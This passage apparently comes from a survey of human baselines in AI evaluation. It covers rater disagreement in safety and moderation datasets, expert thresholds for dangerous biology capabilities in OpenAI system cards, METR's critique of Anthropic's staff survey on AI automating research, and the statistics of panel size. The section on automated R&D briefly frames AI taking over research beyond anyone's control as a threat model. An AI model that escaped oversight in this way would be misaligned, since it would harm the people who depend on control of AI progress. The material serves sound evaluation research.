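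An index above 1 means a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To test whether chance could explain a result, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and counted how often the shuffled groups produced one as extreme. The table lists the five combinations of ethnicity and gender that stood out.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
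|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender alone produced a significant result, and the only ethnic group with an index significantly above 1 was Latine raters (people of Latin American background), at 1.14. White men agreed with one another mainly in seeing little harm, choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while raters overall chose it less than twice as often. White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another, so a single figure for White raters would hide this difference between men and women.

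These groups are small, and only the White men's index was still significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Even the most cohesive group had an alpha of only 0.24, so a person's ethnicity and gender poorly predict how they will rate a particular conversation.

Homan and colleagues also found that combinations of rater characteristics mattered more than single ones. They modelled the ratings of 252 people in the United States and India, covering these 350 conversations and 990 others. Neither gender nor the main ethnic categories had a clear effect alone, but East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to see a problem. The paper is inconsistent about age. According to its text, older people gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, they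 gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

### D3code: eight regions of the world

All the raters of the 350 conversations lived in one country. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, with more than 500 from each of eight regions. Each person rated 40 English-language social media comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

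Some comments divided the regions evenly. For a hostile comment about transgender athletes and students, the majority vote was "offensive" in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries. It was "not offensive" in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). A comment about Donald Trump's supporters and Christianity also divided the regions four to four, but into different groups. A company that hired all its annotators in one region could therefore get a different answer key from one that hired elsewhere.

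Single comments are weak evidence, though, because a region's verdict may come from only three people. Even if every region were evenly divided over a comment, with three raters per region the eight regions would still split four to four 27% of the time. The researchers had also favoured comments that earlier raters disagreed on when choosing which to include.

The pattern across the whole collection is more convincing. The same index and shuffling test showed that raters agreed more within their region than outside it in sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22). The index was close to 1 in the Sinosphere and the Indian cultural sphere, so raters there agreed with each other about as much as with raters elsewhere. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned religion, gender identity or sexual orientation.

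Language may account for some of the differences. Raters could say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. People in mainly English-speaking countries probably did not understand English less well, so raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings were guesses.

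### Jury learning: choosing whose judgement counts

A company that trains a moderation system on majority votes has chosen whose views count, even if nobody there thought about it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a method that forces someone to make the choice openly. It works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment.
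2. Have the person responsible for the system specify a jury, such as six women and six men, with equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and Hispanic members.
3. Draw 100 juries of that description from the annotators, and predict every juror's rating.
4. Average the ratings within each jury, and use the median jury's average as the verdict.

The jury's racial composition matters. For example, the share of jurors expected to call the lynching conversation unsafe would rise from about 45% with nine White and three Black jurors to 53% with six of each.

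Gordon and colleagues built their system from 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators. An ordinary model, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about each annotator's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual reduced it to 0.61. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from differences between people in the same groups. The ordinary model was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators.

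The researchers then asked volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The original annotators were 74% White, whereas the 16 usable juries were about three quarters non-White. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary model's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that annotators disagreed about. That figure overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the jury system was also more accurate. It predicted the average rating of ten annotators better than the ordinary model did, even with no change in who those annotators were.

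The jurors' votes are also only predictions. Nobody asks the real annotators about the new comment, and they never discuss it as a real jury would. If the model misjudges the views of a small group, the jury includes members of that group without reflecting what they think.

### Human-level moderation, by which humans?

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) notes that language models are increasingly promoted as better than human moderators. The evidence for such claims comes from comparisons with very different people.

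*MME-Safety* (2026) concludes that GPT-4o judges harm about as well as human experts. Its 35 annotators labelled 20 samples each, and GPT-4o matched their majority vote on the severity of harm 94% of the time. A model only has to agree with the majority to do well on this comparison, which does not show whether any group of annotators was regularly outvoted.

In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, GPT-4o agreed with 18 bilingual annotators at a kappa of 0.64. The annotators' guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's instructions, so this is a fair test of whether people and a model apply a shared set of definitions the same way, but not of whether South Asian users would define harm as the guidelines do.

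*AICompanionBench* (2026) relied on one trained annotator to label 2,123 conversations with AI companions. The annotator's first labels agreed only moderately with the combined answer of six AI models (kappa = 0.59). The annotator then revised the labels using the models' answers as a reference. Models scored against the final labels may therefore get credit for agreeing with other models.

How competent a model looks can depend on whether it is compared with untrained raters or experts. A model that perfectly matched the DICES crowd's majority vote would pass 105 of the 350 conversations that the experts called unsafe.

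Working moderators are the natural comparison for a platform that wants to automate their jobs, but their decisions are an incomplete answer key. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined posts similar to ones that the social network Bluesky had moderated. Annotators judged nearly 35% of them to be unsafe posts that Bluesky had missed. A model that caught these posts would be marked wrong if Bluesky's decisions were the answer key. Moderators may never have seen some of the posts, so this is weak evidence that their judgement was poor.

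The third possible comparison is with members of the group affected. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model could replace a human annotator, and applies it to DICES. Four models passed against the whole pool of raters: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. When the models had to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma did. The other three failed with Latine raters. There were only 22 Latine raters, and a model is more likely to fail at least one of 13 tests than a single test. Even so, anyone who claims that Gemini can stand in for "human raters" should specify which raters.

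Members of a group sometimes see less harm than outsiders do, for example when they use a reclaimed slur among themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models treat such language, checking both whether a moderation policy allows for it and whether the model follows that policy.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups called some content unsafe that the majority had called safe. It suggests adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's. These additions can only make the system stricter, so they would help people whose objections the majority ignored, but not people whose harmless remarks the majority flagged.

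### Two people and one written policy

If personal views of harm differ so much, an obvious solution is to write a policy and ask only whether someone broke it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how well two people can do this, using conversations in which AI agents handled simulated requests to an airline and a shop, such as cancelling a booking. Im and a colleague from the same company independently read 120 of the conversations, along with the written policy and the agent's actions.

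| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
| Was it right to change the customer's records, or to leave them alone? | 75% | 0.48 |
| Did it comply with the policy? First attempt | 65% | 0.32 |
| Did it comply with the policy? After narrowing the question | 74% | 0.31 |

After the first attempt, the two raters met and agreed to judge only the final outcome, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected the mistake would count as compliant. They agreed more often afterwards, but kappa did not improve. Both answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. They settled the remaining disagreements through discussion.

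Im then compared four automatic evaluators with the settled labels. On policy compliance, they agreed with the labels on an estimated 60% to 67% of all conversations, while an evaluator that always answered "compliant" would have agreed on 69%. A developer could still describe the four evaluators as nearly human-level, because two people initially agreed with each other on 65%.

Two colleagues are too few to show how well people can apply a policy. But they had the same document and evidence, and the subject was airline bookings and shop orders, which are less contentious than hate speech.

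### One enforceable rule

There is a good argument for enforcing one rule despite some disagreement, because a platform has to either keep a post or remove it, and its users need to know the rule in advance. Meta's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach. It describes training models to apply a given policy with "expert-level" accuracy, so whether a rater likes the policy is irrelevant.

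Some researchers who study disagreement accept part of this argument. Davani and colleagues say that a group's tendency to find more content offensive does not necessarily mean it should have a different moderation policy. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a clear position and escape blame for their decisions.

A single rule works best when it can be checked against facts. In Im's sample, agents broke the policy 11 times by changing customers' records. A simple program caught all 11 violations by checking whether each task called for a change and whether one had happened. An AI judge that read the conversations and the policy caught none. No such program can decide whether a joke is hateful, so someone still has to choose whose judgment to use for that kind of rule.

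Some of the disagreement is certainly just carelessness, so researchers try to screen out careless raters. In DICES, the researchers looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. This inspection matters because a rater with a sincere minority view will also disagree often. Davani and colleagues avoided that risk by mixing five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's 40 and removing anyone who failed even one of these checks.

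Careless answers could still create false differences between groups if careless raters were more common in one group. The published totals for DICES show that the researchers removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. They removed none of the 22 Latine raters. A slightly stricter or looser filter might therefore change the results for men more than those for women.

But carelessness does not explain the main patterns well. Random answers lower agreement within a group, yet White men in DICES agreed with one another more than with outsiders, and so did Latine women. If these results were only noise, shuffling the raters' demographic profiles would often have produced them too. Raters who gave identical answers without reading could have raised agreement, so it matters that the researchers checked for them. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere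 disagreement from error.

A platform can enforce one policy and still publish a separate pass rate for each group of raters. Chatbot A's 95% would then appear beside the 80% from minority raters, and the platform would have to defend its rule to the people who bear most of the harm.

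## Expert baselines in decisions about dangerous capabilities

AI companies have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so companies ask the model difficult questions about laboratory work and compare its score with that of human experts, using the experts' score as a warning threshold.

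OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help. OpenAI calls its warning lines "indicative thresholds" because it also considers laboratory studies and outside testers' findings before choosing a level and the matching safeguards.

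### Four tests and three kinds of expert score

A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) compares several models with experts on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The table adds some details of the panels and tests from OpenAI's July card for the next model, GPT-5.6.

| Subject of the test | Questions | Human reference in April | Experts tested | Models above it |
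|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 350 | 22.1%, median expert | 36 | All |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54%, consensus of experts | 19 | None |
| Know-how from hands-on experience | 60 | 80%, consensus of experts | Not given | Only GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4%, 80th percentile of experts | 12 | GPT-5.5, at least |

The last entry is an inference. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on that test and that GPT-5.5 had scored higher, so GPT-5.5 must have scored above 36.4%.

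A consensus baseline is the score of the answers that a group of experts agreed on. For the 80% figure, OpenAI describes the method as "treating the most common expert response to each question as correct". Taken literally, this would make the baseline 100%, so OpenAI presumably marked the most common responses against a separate answer key. Because a majority vote usually beats a typical voter, a model can score below a consensus baseline and still outscore most of the experts who contributed to it.

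OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 gave two expert baselines for the hands-on test, a median score of 57% and a consensus score of 80%. On a test of 60 questions, that gap is about 14 correct answers. Every model in the comparison scored between the two, so each did better than a typical expert but none matched the experts' combined answers. By April 2026, the comparison included only the 80% baseline.

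GPT-5.5 Pro answered 49 of 60 questions correctly (81.67%), beating the expert consensus score of 48 by one question.

SecureBio (2026), the non-profit that supplied the virology questions, tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in the same month and found that the model exceeded all human expert scores on its knowledge tests. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 scored below the experts on two tests, because the questions were different and OpenAI's two expert baselines were consensus scores.

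A model can also beat experts on written questions without being more useful to an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical national security scenarios. According to OpenAI, the center found that GPT-5.5 was not broadly more capable of this than a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse requests.

### Questions matched to each expert's specialty

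The 22.1% comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio gave each of its 36 experts questions matched to their specialty. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how virologists do in their own specialties, but not of how a virologist would score on the whole test, where many questions would be outside their specialty.

Suppose a test covers three specialties equally, and every expert gets 40% of the questions right in their own specialty and 10% in each of the other two. Each expert would score (40 + 10 + 10) / 3, or 20%, on the whole test. A model that scores 30% in every specialty would score lower than each expert in that expert's own specialty, but higher than all of them on the whole test.

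The 40% is what a team would score if it had one specialist in each field and always let the right one answer. It is the better reference for assessing the risk from an organised group that could recruit such a team. The 20% is closer to the help already available to somebody who knows a single virologist.

Matching questions to each expert's field also makes percentiles harder to interpret, because one expert may rank above another only by having had easier questions. The fairest comparison would score the model on each expert's own questions and count how many experts it beat. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to disclose when people answered only questions in their own field. OpenAI's descriptions of the virology test in its July and September cards give the number of experts but do not mention the matching.

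The answer format also matters. Each virology question comes with four to ten statements, and a test taker gets credit only for picking all the true ones and no others. With five statements, guessing true or false for each gives a 1 in 32 chance of getting the question right, compared with 1 in 5 for guessing the single best of five answers.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found that OpenAI had used the easier, single-answer format in its 2025 report on o3. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so there appeared to have been no progress. In the harder format, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The experts had scored 22.1% in the harder format, so o3's lead over them is about 22 points when both use that format, but 37 points if their score is compared with OpenAI's 59%. Some of the difference between OpenAI's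 and SecureBio's results may come from the questions, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test. OpenAI has since adopted the harder format.

### Which expert for which threat

OpenAI's High level concerns help given to novices, so the median expert is a sensible reference for it. An untrained person who can consult a model as capable as an ordinary specialist, at any hour and without arousing suspicion, has help that most novices could not otherwise get. If OpenAI waited until the model beat a panel's consensus, the warning would come late.

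The Critical level concerns people who are already experts. They gain little from a model that knows less than they do, so the model should be compared with the best people in the field or a strong team. A consensus baseline approximates such a team if its members have the right mix of specialties.

Setting the line too low also has drawbacks. Extra safeguards make a model less useful to legitimate biologists, and *STREAM* warns that a poorly motivated panel can make a model look riskier than it is. Using the panel's 80th percentile gives some protection against this, because it doesn't depend on how badly the least interested members did.

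The strength of the evidence also depends on which conclusion the company wants to draw. Scoring above a high threshold is strong evidence that a model has a skill. Scoring below a low threshold is strong evidence that it lacks the skill, but scoring below a high one is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's models still fail only one of the four tests, the one on published procedures, where the threshold is 54%. OpenAI's card doesn't give the median score for those 19 scientists, so readers can't tell from it whether the models are worse than a typical one of them.

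### How OpenAI's lines changed during 2026

In July, OpenAI changed two of the four references. For virology, it raised the warning line from 22.1% to 31%. It had called the 22.1% a "median" in April but now described it as the mean of the 36 experts. The 31% is OpenAI's estimate of the 80th percentile, rounded from the 30.8% scored by the expert at the 78th percentile. The reference for published procedures stayed at 54%, but OpenAI now called it the 80th percentile instead of a consensus.

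OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps these changes. It reports two scores for each test because Astra refuses to answer some of the questions.

| Subject of the test | Line in September | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31%, 80th percentile | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures | 54%, 80th percentile | 41.4% | 45.4% |
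| Hands-on know-how | 80%, consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36.4%, 80th percentile | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored far above both the April virology threshold and the higher new one, so raising the threshold did not change the result. A model that scored 25% would have passed the April threshold but not the new one.

OpenAI does not explain why it changed the label for the 54%. A consensus score and an 80th percentile are calculated differently and would rarely be the same number, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Among 19 people, the 80th percentile is about the score of the fourth- or fifth-best. Astra scores below 54% under either label, but the correct label determines whether it did worse than the experts' combined answer or worse than roughly the fourth-best expert.

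OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a determined user might get around them, and this choice decides the result on the hands-on test. Astra scored 63.3% (38 of 60) with refusals counted as failures and 90.0% (54 of 60) with them counted as successes, so it must have refused about 16 questions. It would have needed to answer 10 of those correctly to reach the threshold of 48. It could probably have done so, since it answered 86% of the other questions correctly. If it had only guessed among the four options, it would have got about 4 right and stayed below the threshold.

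By OpenAI's count, Astra was above three of the four lines, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. If refusals counted as wrong, Astra would be above only two. But if OpenAI had kept the 57% median from the o1 card as its line on the hands-on test, Astra would be above three even with refusals counted as wrong. OpenAI thinks the hands-on and unpublished-procedure tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and it is considering dropping both.

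For the Critical level, OpenAI has also asked experts how high a score would be worrying. In April it set the line at 50% on a test of protein binding and 80% on a test of DNA design. By July, after a survey of 20 independent experts and advice from its own specialists, it had made the first line stricter, at 30%, and the second more lenient, at 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and 13.7%, below both the old and new lines.

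OpenAI began replacing those tests in September. It set the lines for three new ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said each was difficult to set. These experts have the same job as an Angoff panel choosing a pass mark and may disagree just as much, but OpenAI published only the final lines. On two of the three tests, Astra's best scores were 0.40 against a line of 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75, so a somewhat lower line would not have changed either result. The closest result was on an older test, where Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional line of 0.600, also based on expert advice. Astra would have exceeded a line of 0.5.

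OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both new models, Astra and Sol, are again rated High in biology. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the description of an exploratory test in which a model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Disagreement between experts about the right answer matters less here because the answer key comes from laboratory results, though 21 is a small sample.

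### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Companies also look for signs that AI could take over AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's control. By early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the company's tests for this that those tests were no longer informative. In its February risk report, Anthropic nevertheless argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

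The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. This question compares the model with a human baseline that nobody had measured. Each respondent had to imagine an entry-level researcher and guess what the model could do with better tools.

Eleven people answered "unlikely" and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

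Anthropic shared the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations with METR for an outside review of this argument, which METR published in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

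The lowest answer on the form was "below 50%", so fifteen people who each thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as fifteen who thought it was 45%. The respondents all gave the same answer, but their estimates could have been almost 50 points apart. A 45% chance would also be far too high to support a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

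Anthropic checked only the answers that suggested higher risk, which can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. Suppose three of the eleven who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question and would otherwise have given a higher estimate. Their mistakes would have stayed in the result, while Anthropic corrected mistakes in the other direction. METR also worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries.

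The wording may have pushed people the same way. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next danger level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether people can judge such things at all. The second concern came from its own experiments on programmers' productivity, which had made it doubt that people accurately estimate AI's effect on their work.

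METR also objected that showing a model cannot fully replace a researcher does not rule out an enormous speed-up in research. This could still happen if AI ran the experiments, wrote the code and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A better survey would not have solved this problem.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, for two reasons. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research independently in the key fields, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any risky field of science. Anthropic could not have used the second reason to justify releasing the model, because those months of public use came after the release.

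METR was not completely independent in this, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic removed nothing, and METR published its criticisms along with its points of agreement.

Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and the question is now more pressing. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement in November, while GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that level.

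### What companies should report about their experts

*STREAM (ChemBio)* would make many of these problems visible. For a human baseline, it requires a company to publish:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the company recruited them;
- their scores, with a margin of error and a reason for the choice of statistic;
- any differences between the human test and the AI's, such as a shorter set of questions;
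- how much time people had, how long they actually spent, what they could look up and what gave them a reason to try hard.

All of this has to appear in the company's own report, even if another organisation tested the people. Some items earn only partial credit if the company gives the bare minimum. For example, a company that states its experts' fields but not how it found them meets the minimum for describing its sample.

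A company without a human baseline has to explain why. *STREAM* accepts that testing people may be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, or that it may be pointless because older models are already far ahead of experts. The company must also offer another comparison, such as a survey of experts about which scores would be worrying. A developer whose model is not among the strongest may instead compare it with one that is. *STREAM* warns against relying too much on comparisons between models, because if every new model only has to look similar to the last one, dangerous abilities can build up without any model crossing a danger threshold.

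Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and 8 were fully met by at least one. The best results on a single test were lower, at 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini, counting partial credit.

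Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored above the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's report included labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, which the other two companies' reports lacked. None of the three companies stated what results would have changed its conclusion about how dangerous its model was.

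These grades are human judgements. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded separately, then all three discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. They also asked the companies for corrections. But all three had helped write *STREAM*, and they acknowledge that other people could reasonably grade some items differently. The companies had published their reports before the standard existed. A high grade would mean only that a report was clear, since *STREAM* does not assess whether the tests were good.

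OpenAI's September card still leaves out much of what the standard requires. For the test on published procedures, OpenAI gives the number of scientists and their qualifications, a PhD and more than a year of laboratory work. It does not say how it recruited them, how much time they had, what it paid them or how uncertain the 54% is. For the hands-on test, where the choice between a median and a consensus changes the baseline by 23 points, it does not give the number of experts.

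## How much uncertainty the raters add

If a company tests 12 experts, another 12 from the same field would produce a different average. The likely size of the difference depends mainly on the number of experts, and a longer test does little to reduce it.

Expert panels of about 12 people are common, and OpenAI used 12 scientists for one of its biology tests. Suppose 12 experts and a model take a test of 100 questions. The experts average 70%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the model scores 77%. The standard error, which measures how much the average typically varies from one panel to the next, is 12 / √12, or about 3.5 points. With 12 people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors to each side, so the experts' average is 70 ± 7.6 points. The model's score is just inside that range, so its 7-point lead doesn't establish that it outperforms the average expert.

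Treating the 12 experts' 1,200 answers as independent is a common mistake that makes the same lead look conclusive, because it gives a margin of error of only 2.6 points. Each expert's skill affects all 100 of their answers, so the panel is a sample of 12 people, however many answers each of them gives.

### Why more questions do not help

When K people all answer the same N items, the variance of their average score (the square of its standard error) has three parts:

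variance of the average = person variance / K + item variance / N + remainder / (N × K)

Person variance measures how much people differ in ability, and item variance measures how much items differ in difficulty. The remaining variance comes from everything else, such as a lucky guess or an expert having published on the subject of one question. Only adding more people reduces the uncertainty that comes from person variance.

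In the example, let the person variance be 130, the item variance 570 and the remainder 1,400, all in squared percentage points. They add up to 2,100, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when 70% of answers are right (70 × 30). With 12 people and 100 questions, the three parts contribute 10.8, 5.7 and 1.2 to the variance of the average score.

The item part matters less when the model answers the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. For a claim about this test alone, the item part does not count, and the other two parts add up to 12, whose square root is the standard error of 3.5 used above. A claim about all questions of this kind needs a wider margin of error, because the model's lead may be larger on some questions than on others.

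The table shows the 95% margin of error on the experts' average for this particular test, with panels and tests of different sizes.

| Experts | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 7.6 points |
| 12 | 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 12 | Unlimited | 7.2 points |
| 14 | 100 | 6.9 points |
| 24 | 100 | 5.1 points |
| 48 | 100 | 3.5 points |

Even with unlimited test questions, the current panel would be too small to settle whether the 7-point lead is real. Adding two experts, to make 14, would be just enough if the observed lead stayed at 7 points. But a study planned with 14 experts would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true 7-point lead over the whole field, because about half of such panels would show a smaller lead by chance. About 25 experts would raise that chance to 80%.

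The calculation also treats the model's score as exact. Many models score differently when someone runs them again, which widens the margin further.

A margin of error doesn't account for the bias from testing the wrong people or giving them a reason not to try. If METR had timed a thousand contractors under its pay scheme, it would only have measured more precisely how people work when giving up on a hard task can make financial sense.

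For the margin of error that *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires on a human baseline, a graph with unlabelled error bars is not enough.

### Superhuman, human-level or undecided

Claims of "superhuman" and "human-level" performance need different statistical tests. A "superhuman" claim needs a superiority test, in which the whole confidence interval for the AI's lead must be above zero.

Microsoft's 2018 definition of parity in translation allowed a model to be called human-level whenever that test found no significant difference. By that definition, any model that scored between 62.4% and 77.6% would match the 12 experts. Testing fewer people would make parity easier to claim. With only three experts and the same spread of scores, the range would run from about 40% to almost 100%.

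A claim of equal performance needs a margin, m, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Researchers should choose it before they see the results. The table shows what each claim requires.

| Claim | Test | The interval for the AI's lead must lie |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is better than people | Superiority | Above 0 |
| The AI is not meaningfully worse | Non-inferiority | Above −m |
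| The AI is about as good as people | Equivalence | Between −m and +m |

For the model that scored 77%, the 95% interval for its lead over the experts runs from −0.6 to 14.6 points. If the margin is 5 points, the model is non-inferior, meaning it is not meaningfully worse than the experts. It could still be slightly worse or far better, so the test establishes neither superiority nor equivalence. Non-inferiority is enough to support a claim of "human-level" performance if that term includes everything above human level.

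Equivalence is hard to show with a small panel. Researchers usually test it with a 90% interval, which for 12 experts extends 6.2 points to each side. If the equivalence margin were 5 points, a model that matched the experts' score of 70% would still fail. The panel would need at least 18 experts for any score to pass.

### Multi-reader studies of medical AI

Researchers who test AI on medical images usually deal with both problems by running a multi-reader study, in which many doctors and the AI read scans from the same patients. The analysis treats both the doctors and the patients as samples from larger populations, so the interval allows for the chance that other doctors would have done better or worse.

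*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) describes a large study of this type, called PANORAMA. According to The ASCO Post's *Pancreatic Cancer Detection*, the researchers developed an AI system using CT scans of 2,310 patients. They reserved for testing the scans of another 1,130 patients from five centres in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. Sixty-eight radiologists read scans from 391 of these patients.

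As in the study of eye scans, the score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* reports scores of 0.88 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.91) for the radiologists as a group and 0.92 (0.89 to 0.94) for the AI.

The researchers had set a margin of 0.05 in advance. They tested for non-inferiority first, and when the AI passed, they tested for superiority, and it passed again. Testing in this order prevents researchers from trying several tests and reporting whichever one succeeds. The slight overlap between the two intervals does not undermine the result, because the AI and the radiologists read scans of the same patients. An unusually difficult set of patients would have lowered both scores, so the difference between them is more certain than either score alone.

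PANORAMA therefore supports the claim that the AI is better than the average radiologist in such a study. This does not mean that the AI is better than radiologists in their everyday work, as an earlier study of prostate cancer shows. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024) compared an AI system with 62 radiologists. The AI scored 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*.

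The researchers also compared the AI with readings from routine hospital practice, where several kinds of specialist contribute. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports that the AI did not show non-inferiority to those readings, though this does not prove that it was worse. The same system was therefore better than one group of human readers but had not been shown to match another.

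The choice of margin can also determine whether an AI passes. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested a commercial system on 252 patients in Britain. The AI scored 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95, and the researchers declared the AI non-inferior because they considered a difference of 10% acceptable. With PANORAMA's margin of 0.05, the AI would almost certainly have failed, because its deficit of 0.04 would have left only 0.01 to spare and a test on 252 patients is much less precise than that. Whether a 10% difference is acceptable is a medical question that depends on what happens to the patients whose cancer the AI misses.

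### Generalizability theory

Planning with the variance formula requires knowing the sizes of its parts. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in 1972, estimates them by dividing the variance of scores among its sources, such as test takers, items, raters and the combinations of these.

The method starts with a generalizability study, in which researchers collect scores from several raters on the same items and estimate how much each source contributes to the variance in scores. In a decision study, they then use those estimates to predict how precise a planned evaluation would be. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to divide each part of the variance by the number of people, items or repetitions that the plan averages over. It recommends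 a small pilot to find out where most of the variance comes from before spending the main budget.

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that the first stage can't separate a real strength on an item from a lucky guess if each test taker answers each item only once. The formula above therefore combines the two in the remainder.

The theory applies to judges as well as test takers. When judges score the outputs of several AI systems, a uniformly strict judge does no harm to the ranking, provided that the judge scores every system. The trouble comes from judges who favour different systems. With s for systems, i for items and j for judges, the reliability of the ranking is

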